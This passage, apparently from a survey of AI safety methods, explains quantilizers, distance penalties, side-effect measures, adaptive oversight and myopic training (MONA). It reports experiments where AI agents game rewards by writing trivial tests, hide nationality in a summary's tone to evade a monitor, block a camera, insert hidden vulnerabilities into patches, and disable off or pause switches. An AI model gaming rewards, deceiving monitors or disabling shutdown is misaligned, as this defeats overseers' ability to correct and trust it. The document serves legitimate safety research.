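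Quantilizing each action separately can fail to prevent harm that comes from a combination of actions. Imagine a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, while a second computer records each purchase as a 1 and each sale as a 0. After a million trades, the second computer runs the record as a program. The base distribution gives buying and selling equal probability, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5, which samples from the top half of that distribution, can choose every trade freely. It can therefore write any million-bit program.

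For q = 0.1, the total harm stays within ten times the base distribution's harm if the steps don't affect one another and their harms add up. To rely on this bound, designers would have to know that no combination of steps is dangerous, which is hard to establish for a system that writes software.

The planner could instead rank complete ten-step plans and pick from the top tenth. This restores the factor of ten, but the planner benefits far less from its search. It can do about as well as choosing the best of ten complete plans, whereas before it could choose the best of ten options at every step.

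### Successors and power

A quantilizer might also build a planner without its restraint. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing procedure when it improves itself or creates another agent. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is rare enough in the base distribution. The 1/q limit applies to that choice as to any other. However, power companies already use optimisation software, so a base distribution drawn from their engineers may include many plans to install more of it.

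Limiting optimisation doesn't remove the tendency towards power either. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision rules they analyse. In their Pac-Man example, a satisficer might accept any outcome worth at least 5 and pick at random among those it accepts. Under two of the six goals, death is worth 0 and the character always survives. Under the other four, the satisficer accepts both death and one piece of fruit and chooses each half the time, so none of the goals makes death more likely than survival.

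A quantilizer with q = 2/3 behaves the same way if the three outcomes are equally likely in the base distribution. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses a uniform base distribution. A base distribution drawn from the behaviour of people who almost never seize power would be safer, because the quantilizer would seize power at most 1/q times as often as they do.

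### Penalising distance from a base policy

Companies that train language models commonly use a softer limit. They start from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and subtract a penalty as the new policy moves away from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the adjusted reward as:

reward = reward model's score − β × KL(new policy, base policy)

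Here β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P(a) / p(a)) over answers sampled from the new policy, where P(a) and p(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the new and base policies. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimisation, which can make a language model write nonsense.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log(100), or about 4.6, from its base distribution. A penalty on divergence can keep a planner equally close on average but gives a weaker guarantee about rare disasters. With β = 1, always choosing a one-in-a-million plan incurs a penalty of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 points. If a faulty evaluator scores that plan 20 points above all the others, the best policy under the penalty chooses it 99.8 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose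 it at most once in ten thousand times, because it uses only the ranking of the plans, not the size of the gap.

Another common limit is early stopping, in which developers end training after a set period, before the system has learned to exploit its objective fully. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment.

### Goldilocks' law

Theorem 3 in the same paper, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, gives a reason to expect that some intermediate level of optimisation is best. The agent starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. It then shifts towards policies with high proxy scores:

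P(π) = P₀(π) × exp(λ × f(π)) / Z

The expected proxy score of policy π is f(π), Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps its starting mixture and achieves the contemporary value, which is roughly the value of leaving things as they are. As λ grows, the agent approaches a maximiser.

According to the theorem, some proxy and some λ above zero together do better than the contemporary value, however little information designers can supply about their preferences. The only substantial condition is that some policies in the starting mixture are sometimes better than others.

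To prove it, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy from a small multiple, η, of the true reward plus independent random noise. The noise cancels out on average. As λ starts to rise from zero, the true value therefore increases at a rate of

η × the average variance in true value among the starting policies

With any positive variance, a small amount of optimisation is better than none. Theorem 1 shows that a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe when its objective contains too little information. Where both theorems apply, some limited level of optimisation is therefore better than either none or a very high level.

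The improvement may be tiny. If η and the variance are both 0.01, the true value initially rises by only 0.0001 for each unit of λ, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The theorem also doesn't show how hard the planner should optimise. Its formula for the improvement contains the true reward, which the designers can't write down, and it describes only the first small increase in optimisation, so it doesn't give the point at which optimising harder starts to do harm. The theorem doesn't cover every proxy either. A real reward model's errors can systematically favour bad plans, such as ones that make control-room readings look tidy, and then even the first small increase could make things worse.

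When developers can measure the true result, they can look for the best level of optimisation by experiment, as Gao and colleagues did when they traced how the true score rises and falls. In the grid example, however, developers might find out that the level is too high only when it causes a blackout.

### The cost in performance

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind did not expect satisficers and quantilizers to be worthwhile, arguing that they restrict the agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where stronger optimisation would be safe. This judgement is a forecast, since few researchers have tested such methods in leading AI systems.

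*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a much stronger distance penalty delayed the collapse of training in a language model learning to solve mathematics problems, but substantially lowered its accuracy. This trade-off may look worse in mathematics than in other tasks, because a program can check the answers, so there is less reward hacking for the penalty to prevent.

A moderate penalty did better in *Safety Instincts* (2025), which trained models to resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.005, the model withstood 98.3 per cent of attacks and achieved its best scores on general reasoning and programming. Doubling β cut its resistance to 93.6 per cent, because the stronger penalty kept the model closer to the original, which was easier to trick. Distance from a base policy is therefore a sensible measure of danger only if the base policy is safe.

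The same problem affects entropy regularisation, which rewards a system for keeping its choices varied and so holds it close to random behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested it in text versions of small grid-based games, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Training on the visible reward widened the gap between the reward and the safety objective in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and entropy regularisation did not fix this. The models settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before they had discovered safer ones. This is evidence against using random behaviour as a base, but the experiment didn't test a base drawn from the behaviour of careful people.

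More selective limits may cost less. Yu and colleagues criticise methods that hold the whole distribution of answers close to the base, because these penalise every unusual answer equally, including the good ones. Their own penalty, based on prediction error, differs from answer to answer. They varied its weight and measured accuracy on school arithmetic with 512 samples per question:

| Weight on the penalty | Correct answers, per cent |
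|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 |
| 1 (penalty only) | 79.8 |

Here caution improved performance, and an intermediate weight was best. Yu and colleagues could find that weight because they knew the correct answers.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind is also more hopeful about limiting how far a planner relies on its own predictions. One way to do this is minimax regret, a rule that chooses the plan whose worst shortfall from the best available plan is smallest. Suppose plan A leads to one outage in a calm year and ten in a stormy one, while plan B leads to three and four. At worst, A leads to six more outages than B, while B leads to two more than A, so the rule picks B. A planner that minimised expected outages would pick A if it were 90 per cent sure of a calm year. DeepMind expects the purest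 versions of this approach to have significant drawbacks too, but thinks researchers may be able to reduce them considerably while keeping the safety benefits.

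## Penalising side effects

Quantilizers and distance penalties restrict everything a planner does, including harmless plans. An impact measure is more selective, because it doesn't limit how hard the planner searches but penalises it for the changes its plan makes to the rest of the world.

Designers could instead list the side effects they want to avoid and penalise each one, but the list would never be complete. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge as it crosses a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. The planner's objective gives no weight to anything the designers leave out, so the planner will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain on the task.

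A ban on all irreversible changes needs no list, but it forbids too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase standing on its shortest route with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither robot can undo what it did, but only the vase was avoidable. They therefore use a penalty that a large enough task reward can outweigh:

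total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The function d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The weight β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot loses 5 points for breaking either a vase or the eggs for an omelette. It walks around the vase because the detour wastes only 1 point's worth of time, but it breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth 50 points.

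### Relative reachability

One way to measure change is to ask which states the agent can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the chance of ever getting there.

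The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline state). It hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over all states:

d = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A room with a robot on the left or the right and a vase that is intact or broken has four possible states. With γ = 1, all four are reachable at the start. If the robot smashes the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it walks around the vase, the penalty is 0.

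The penalty grows with each broken vase, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2^k. The first vase adds 0.5 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to specify which states matter.

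### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Designers give the agent some auxiliary goals alongside its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it loses points for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

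adjusted reward(a) = task reward(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then switched to that goal. Dividing by the total of these values for doing nothing keeps the penalty on the same scale whatever units the goals use. The weight λ serves the same purpose as β.

Suppose the grid agent has three auxiliary goals: calibrating sensors, sending out bills and forecasting demand. If it does nothing, it could achieve 10, 8 and 5 on them, a total of 23. It can speed up its simulations harshly, by taking over other departments' computers, or gently, by borrowing one spare machine. With λ = 1:

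| Action | Sensors | Bills | Forecasts | Total change | Task reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 10 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 11/23 = 0.522 |
| Gentle | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 1/23 = 0.557 |

The gentle action wins narrowly. If λ were below 0.92, the harsh one would win.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers want. Damaged factory equipment makes almost any product harder to produce, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to achieve the right one too. In small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough. A few random goals may be less informative in a large world, where much of what people care about doesn't affect those goals.

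AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when people want to switch the agent off. An agent that is off can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch raises every Q-value compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful improvements. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that AUP does not reliably stop agents from seeking power.

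### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. Krakovna and colleagues show how this baseline can cause problems, using a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt, even though its task has nothing to do with the sushi. They call this behaviour interference.

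Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. Marklund and colleagues use a similar reference point in their definition of catastrophe. However, penalising differences from this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would break if it stayed on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A grid agent that earned a one-off reward for preventing a blackout would have the same reason to cause one afterwards.

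The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. This baseline can miss delayed harm, because a vase just placed on the belt is still intact. To catch the harm, the agent has to predict what would happen if it did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action.

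Even then, doing nothing is sometimes a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car crashes. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to clean up after itself. If it opens the front door to go shopping, the open door becomes part of the baseline, so leaving the door open adds no penalty.

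### The original tests

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. The AUP experiments used five. In each, the agent had a task to complete and could cause a particular side effect that the designers had left out of its reward. The table shows which versions behaved as intended.

| Version | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a pallet meant for someone else |
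|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of the bad behaviours appear only after designers add a penalty, so a badly chosen penalty can make an agent worse. The results suggest that the design choices mattered more than the auxiliary goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* predicts that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains.

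These agents had advantages that a grid agent would lack. The version of AUP that passed every test planned with a perfect model of its world, and a version without a model disabled the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues chose β for each of their tests by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Nobody would have that score in real use. AUP's designers suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which is safer but doesn't show where to stop.

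Exact relative reachability also compares every pair of states, so it needs a trillion comparisons for a world with a million states. AUP needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal. Turner later applied AUP to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of spreading cells, without losing performance on the task. Newer tests use language models. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether these models will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when the task description doesn't mention the harm.

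*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) removes the penalty weight by ranking the agent's goals in strict order. A version of the AUP penalty ranks above the task, so no task reward can compensate for a larger impact. A strict ranking has the same weakness as a ban, because the reward can never justify side effects that the task requires.

### Adjusting the weight after each violation

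Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change while the agent works. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with any models that can score an action. These models are the overseers, and they can be weaker than the agent. For each decision:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score, U. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person.
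2. Each overseer scores every action. The penalty Δ adds up how far an action's scores differ from the fallback's.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U − λ × Δ.
4. It observes the loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the operators will tolerate, and η scales each adjustment to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions cancel one violation, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 is a violation.

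Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the violation rate after n actions:

violation rate ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀) / η + 1) / n

The starting weight is λ₀, and λ* is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the fallback. If λ₀ = 0 and λ* = 3, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 5.1 per cent after 10,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the system faces.

One experiment tested CCO on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches (code changes) with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed every patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project. The patch written with the least effort served as the fallback.

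| Setting | Vulnerable patches accepted, per cent | Problems solved, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| CCO, 1 per cent target | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| CCO, 5 per cent target | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| CCO, 10 per cent target | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| CCO, 25 per cent target | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| No penalty | 55.0 | 29.0 |

CCO kept close to its targets, but the gains were small. With a 5 per cent target, it solved 43 problems, 7 more than the fallback alone, and accepted 15 vulnerable patches. The agent sabotaged half its best work, which is an extreme case, and the trade-off between solved problems and vulnerable patches would probably be better with an ordinary agent. The penalty may also waste good work because, like AUP, CCO penalises any difference from the fallback. A patch that the overseers rate much better than the fallback loses as many points as one they rate much worse.

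The system can meet the target even when the overseers are poor at spotting sabotage, because violations push λ up until the system retreats to the fallback. In a repeat of the experiment with OpenAI models, the violation rate was 7.1 per cent with one overseer and 4.7 per cent with ten, against a target of 5 per cent. Better overseers mainly allow the system to do more useful work at the same violation rate.

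CCO also adapts quickly. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a 5 per cent target, CCO accepted vulnerable patches 6.1 per cent of the time during the jump, compared with 18.2 per cent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text adventure games that reward unethical choices. In one game, an agent with no penalty committed avoidable violations on 21.5 per cent of its moves and earned an average reward of 54.0. A 15 per cent target cut violations to 12.7 per cent without reducing the average reward. A 5 per cent target cut them to 6.2 per cent, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always taking the safest move. Separate copies of the agent's own model counted the violations in each possible move, and the fallback was the move with the fewest. The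 test therefore assumes a judge that can recognise a violation before it happens.

Engineers running a power grid would have no such judge for many kinds of harm. They might not have a safe fallback either, because a grid that needs constant balancing can fail if the agent does nothing. The update rule adds another danger, because each safe action lowers λ, and a long quiet period therefore makes the system more likely to take risky actions. With the settings above, 200 safe actions in a row would take λ from 3 to 0. λ rises again only after a violation, which is too late if the violation is a blackout that destroys the network's transformers.

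Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO controls a long-run average and is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Setting α to zero stops λ from falling but doesn't prevent the first violation. To guarantee that no violation occurs, λ has to start at B / κ or higher, where B is the largest advantage in U that any action has over the fallback, and κ is the smallest penalty that any harmful action receives. If the overseers give even one harmful action the same score as the fallback, κ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

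### Maximising human power

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent could still do, which can differ from what people could still do. An agent that drains a village's only well may lose nothing if none of its auxiliary goals involves water. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent whose whole objective is to preserve and expand people's options. It doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. It estimates how well each person could achieve a wide range of possible goals:

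a person's power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, allowing for human mistakes and limited information. Someone who can choose any of four outcomes with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt worked only half the time, the sum of the squared chances would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the person would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the chances therefore gives more weight to options that people can rely on.

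To combine people's power, the agent converts each person's bits back into an effective number of options, X, and tries to keep the sum of 1/X low. Two people with two options each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person contributes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however many options the other gains. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from explicit principles, including an aversion to inequality.

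The agent maximises this objective only softly, in case the formula misses something important about power. It usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one. In the experiment, an action with twice the long-term cost of the best one was 32 times less likely to be chosen. As a result, the agent will occasionally do something it has calculated to be harmful.

Unlike CCO, this agent can become cautious before it has seen a disaster. If its world model predicts that a blackout would cost people many of their options, it could reject a plan that risks one. This protection depends on accurate predictions, and Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model.

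The 2025 paper reports one small experiment, in which a locked door separated a person from part of a gridworld. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a tiny world with one person. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

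Heitzig and Potham also analysed simple situations on paper and found some worrying incentives. The agent might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, or become more powerful than the people it serves because only it can use some of its discoveries. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, since pressing it would permanently deprive people of the agent's help. If it considered itself useful enough, it might disable the pause button too, leaving people no easy way to correct it if it was wrong.

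## Training on short horizons with approval of long-term plans

Many of the failures described so far take more than one step. The grid agent loosens the sensors' safety thresholds this week and gets a better outage count next month. If its training gave it no credit for next month's count, it would have no reason to loosen them. It would also have no reason to replace an ageing transformer before winter, so shortening the horizon makes a planner safer but less useful.

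In *MONA*, published in January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a method for removing the incentive to set up such tricks while keeping the incentive for useful preparation. Training credits each action only with the score it gets at the time, but part of that score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model or both.

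MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get a high reward. For example, an agent that loosens outage thresholds gains nothing until it is rewarded for the lower outage count. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough to earn a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch because an agent with many steps has more ways to cheat, and its early steps can weaken later checks or lead to situations that no person has seen before.

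### Two training objectives

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The ordinary kind credits an action with its own reward and with everything that follows:

ordinary objective = r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and γ is the discount factor. MONA keeps only the first step and adds the overseer's approval:

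MONA objective = rᴵ(s₀, a₀) + rᴬ(s₀, a₀)

The immediate reward is rᴵ, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Suppose an agent writes software in two steps. It first writes tests that specify what the program should do, and its first reward is an overseer's rating of those tests. It then writes the program, and its second reward is the share of the tests that the program passes. Weak tests earn a first reward of 0.8 and a second of 1.0, because any program passes them. Good tests earn 0.9 and then only 0.6, because the program fails some of them.

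| Tests | Score now | Score later | Ordinary objective (γ = 1) | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

MONA trains the agent to write good tests, even though weak ones would earn more under ordinary training. It still gives a reward when the program passes the tests, but credits that reward only to the step in which the agent wrote the program. The overseer only has to rate the weak tests slightly lower than the good ones, which doesn't require spotting the trick. Under ordinary training, the overseer would have to rate the weak tests below 0.5 to outweigh the reward they lead to later.

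In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah trace the approval signal to approval-directed agents, which Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, rather than the one it expects to have the best results.

MONA also resembles process supervision, in which developers rate each step of an agent's work. In Filan's *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), a podcast interview, Lindner says that most developers who use process supervision still train the agent to maximise the sum of the ratings. In the example, that sum favours the weak tests.

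### Which future events the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each event to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on an event if it could raise its score by controlling that event. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent has this incentive only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through the event, to a reward in its objective.

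Under ordinary training, each action affects the state of the world, which affects the next state, and so on until the task ends:

action → state 1 → state 2 → … → final state → final reward

Each state along the way also has its own reward, and all of them count. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and every later reward. Under MONA, only two paths lead to a reward that counts:

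action → state 1 → immediate reward

action → state 1 → approval

By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has a control incentive on state 1 and on these two rewards, but on nothing later. When the grid agent chooses whether to loosen the thresholds, next month's outage count is not part of its objective. Training gives the agent no reason to set up the trick, even if it knows the trick would work.

The agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The proof also assumes that later events don't affect approval, which is true only if the overseer forecasts the action's results instead of waiting to see them. The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from the goal a trained network ends up with.

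### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two settings with language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether a later reward also counted towards earlier steps.

The first setting was a real version of the software example. The agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A separate copy of the same model rated the agent's ten tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the experimenters told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The rating of the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program, which gave the agent an even stronger incentive to write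 weak tests under ordinary training.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, always with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they had written, while the MONA agents scored higher on good-quality hidden tests.

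Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since these are correct and should earn the same rating. Lindner thought the rating model, although told to judge correctness, also slightly favoured thorough tests. The team never tried a rater that judged correctness alone. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer somewhat preferring good plans, which is plausible but not certain for a human.

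In the second setting, Gemini summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The experimenters wanted it to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. However, they built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

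The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the finances as sound. When the experimenters changed only the nationality to English, it warned about the thin margin. Changing the nationality label this way sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's, which was about 0.4.

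At first, a copy of Gemini without this training could use the hidden signal almost as well as the agent. Later, the agent read its own summaries much better than the copy did, which suggests the two steps had come to depend on each other.

The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the hiding. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment.

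The third setting was a gridworld of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent's task was to push one box into the hole. It earned 1 for each box that went in and lost 0.01 per move, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box enter. The agent could get both boxes into the hole by pushing one into the camera's line of sight to block its view. The approval signal was the value function of a policy that the experimenters had trained to push in only one box.

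The experimenters also varied how many steps of later reward counted, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). The one-step agent behaved as intended. As the number grew, the agent began to block the camera, starting with the positions where this took the fewest moves. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good behaviour without hacking. Lindner told Filan that these horizons ran from about 5 to 15 steps.

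Random errors are a mild test, because they rarely favour the moves that set up a hack. An overseer with a consistent blind spot could be more dangerous. The range of safe horizons also depended on how long the hack took. Longer horizons stayed safe when blocking the camera required three boxes instead of one, but designers of a real system won't know the length of a hack they haven't thought of.

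Besides steering agents away from discovering hacks, MONA could remove a hack that an agent had already learned. The experimenters started three MONA training runs with an agent that always blocked the camera, and each time it learned to push in a single box instead.

### Why approval has to be a forecast

Approval can be based on observed outcomes instead of overseers' forecasts, which are sometimes wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. A fixed copy of Gemini read each summary and made a decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision earned the reward. The MONA agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

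They think approval is safest when the overseer asks, "Would this action help me finish the task myself?" This also restricts the agent most, because it rules out plans the overseer could not carry out. They expect that the best choice will often be an overseer who judges how useful the action is if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. If the overseer instead lets the whole plan run and then approves the first step according to the final reward, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

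Prediction markets fall in between. If the overseer of the loan agent used a market to predict which summaries would earn high rewards, some traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on the summaries that contain it. The overseer would then approve those summaries without knowing why they earned high rewards.

Filan concluded more generally that the danger is an overseer who correctly predicts a good score but can't see how the agent will get it. An overseer who can't foresee that a trick will work won't approve it, and neither will one who understands the trick. But an engineer might approve the grid agent's plan to commission a second optimiser, knowing only that it will cut the outage count. Lindner agreed that this is the central problem in designing approval and said that the team had no general solution.

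### A reproduction with a learned overseer

The gridworld overseer had an unrealistic advantage because its approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced it with an overseer that learned from examples, using two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it would lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

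| Training method | Intended behaviour, per cent | Reward hacking, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 91.5 |
| MONA, ideal approval | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 11.9 | 0.0 |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from results that DeepMind released with its code, so they are not an independent replication. The agent with the best learned overseer never hacked, but it also failed at the task in most episodes, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

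The low success rate doesn't rule out learned approval either. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. The learned overseer also relied on labels showing which examples were hacks, and a real overseer might not have these. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can recognise hacks.

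### What MONA doesn't prevent

MONA does nothing about single-step hacks. In the software experiment, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The experimenters discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that hacks confined to one step are easier to find and fix, so the size of a step matters. Lindner suggested to Filan that developers choose the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. For example, someone might judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work instead of judging its result after a day.

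For a strong planner, the longest safe step may be very short. The grid agent could cause a blackout with a single command, so even one step might be unsafe. Better overseers could make longer steps safe, but only as far as they can judge what happens within each step.

A model may also pursue a multi-step hack for reasons other than reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe an agent that has acquired its own goals and uses one step to commit its later selves to a plan. MONA doesn't prevent this behavior, although it doesn't reward it. The actions people approve of most at every step may also happen to lead to a hack.

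Even the rule that a shorter horizon means weaker optimisation has exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent chooses between two paths:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only one step takes the upper path and gets the best total by luck. An agent that counts two steps takes the lower path, because it totals 9 and the upper path totals −9. An agent that counts all three takes the upper path again. Similarly, the first step of a hack could happen to look best to an agent with a short horizon. The MONA paper considers this unlikely in practice, but the possibility prevented a proof that MONA rules out any class of hacks.

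### The cost to a competitive developer

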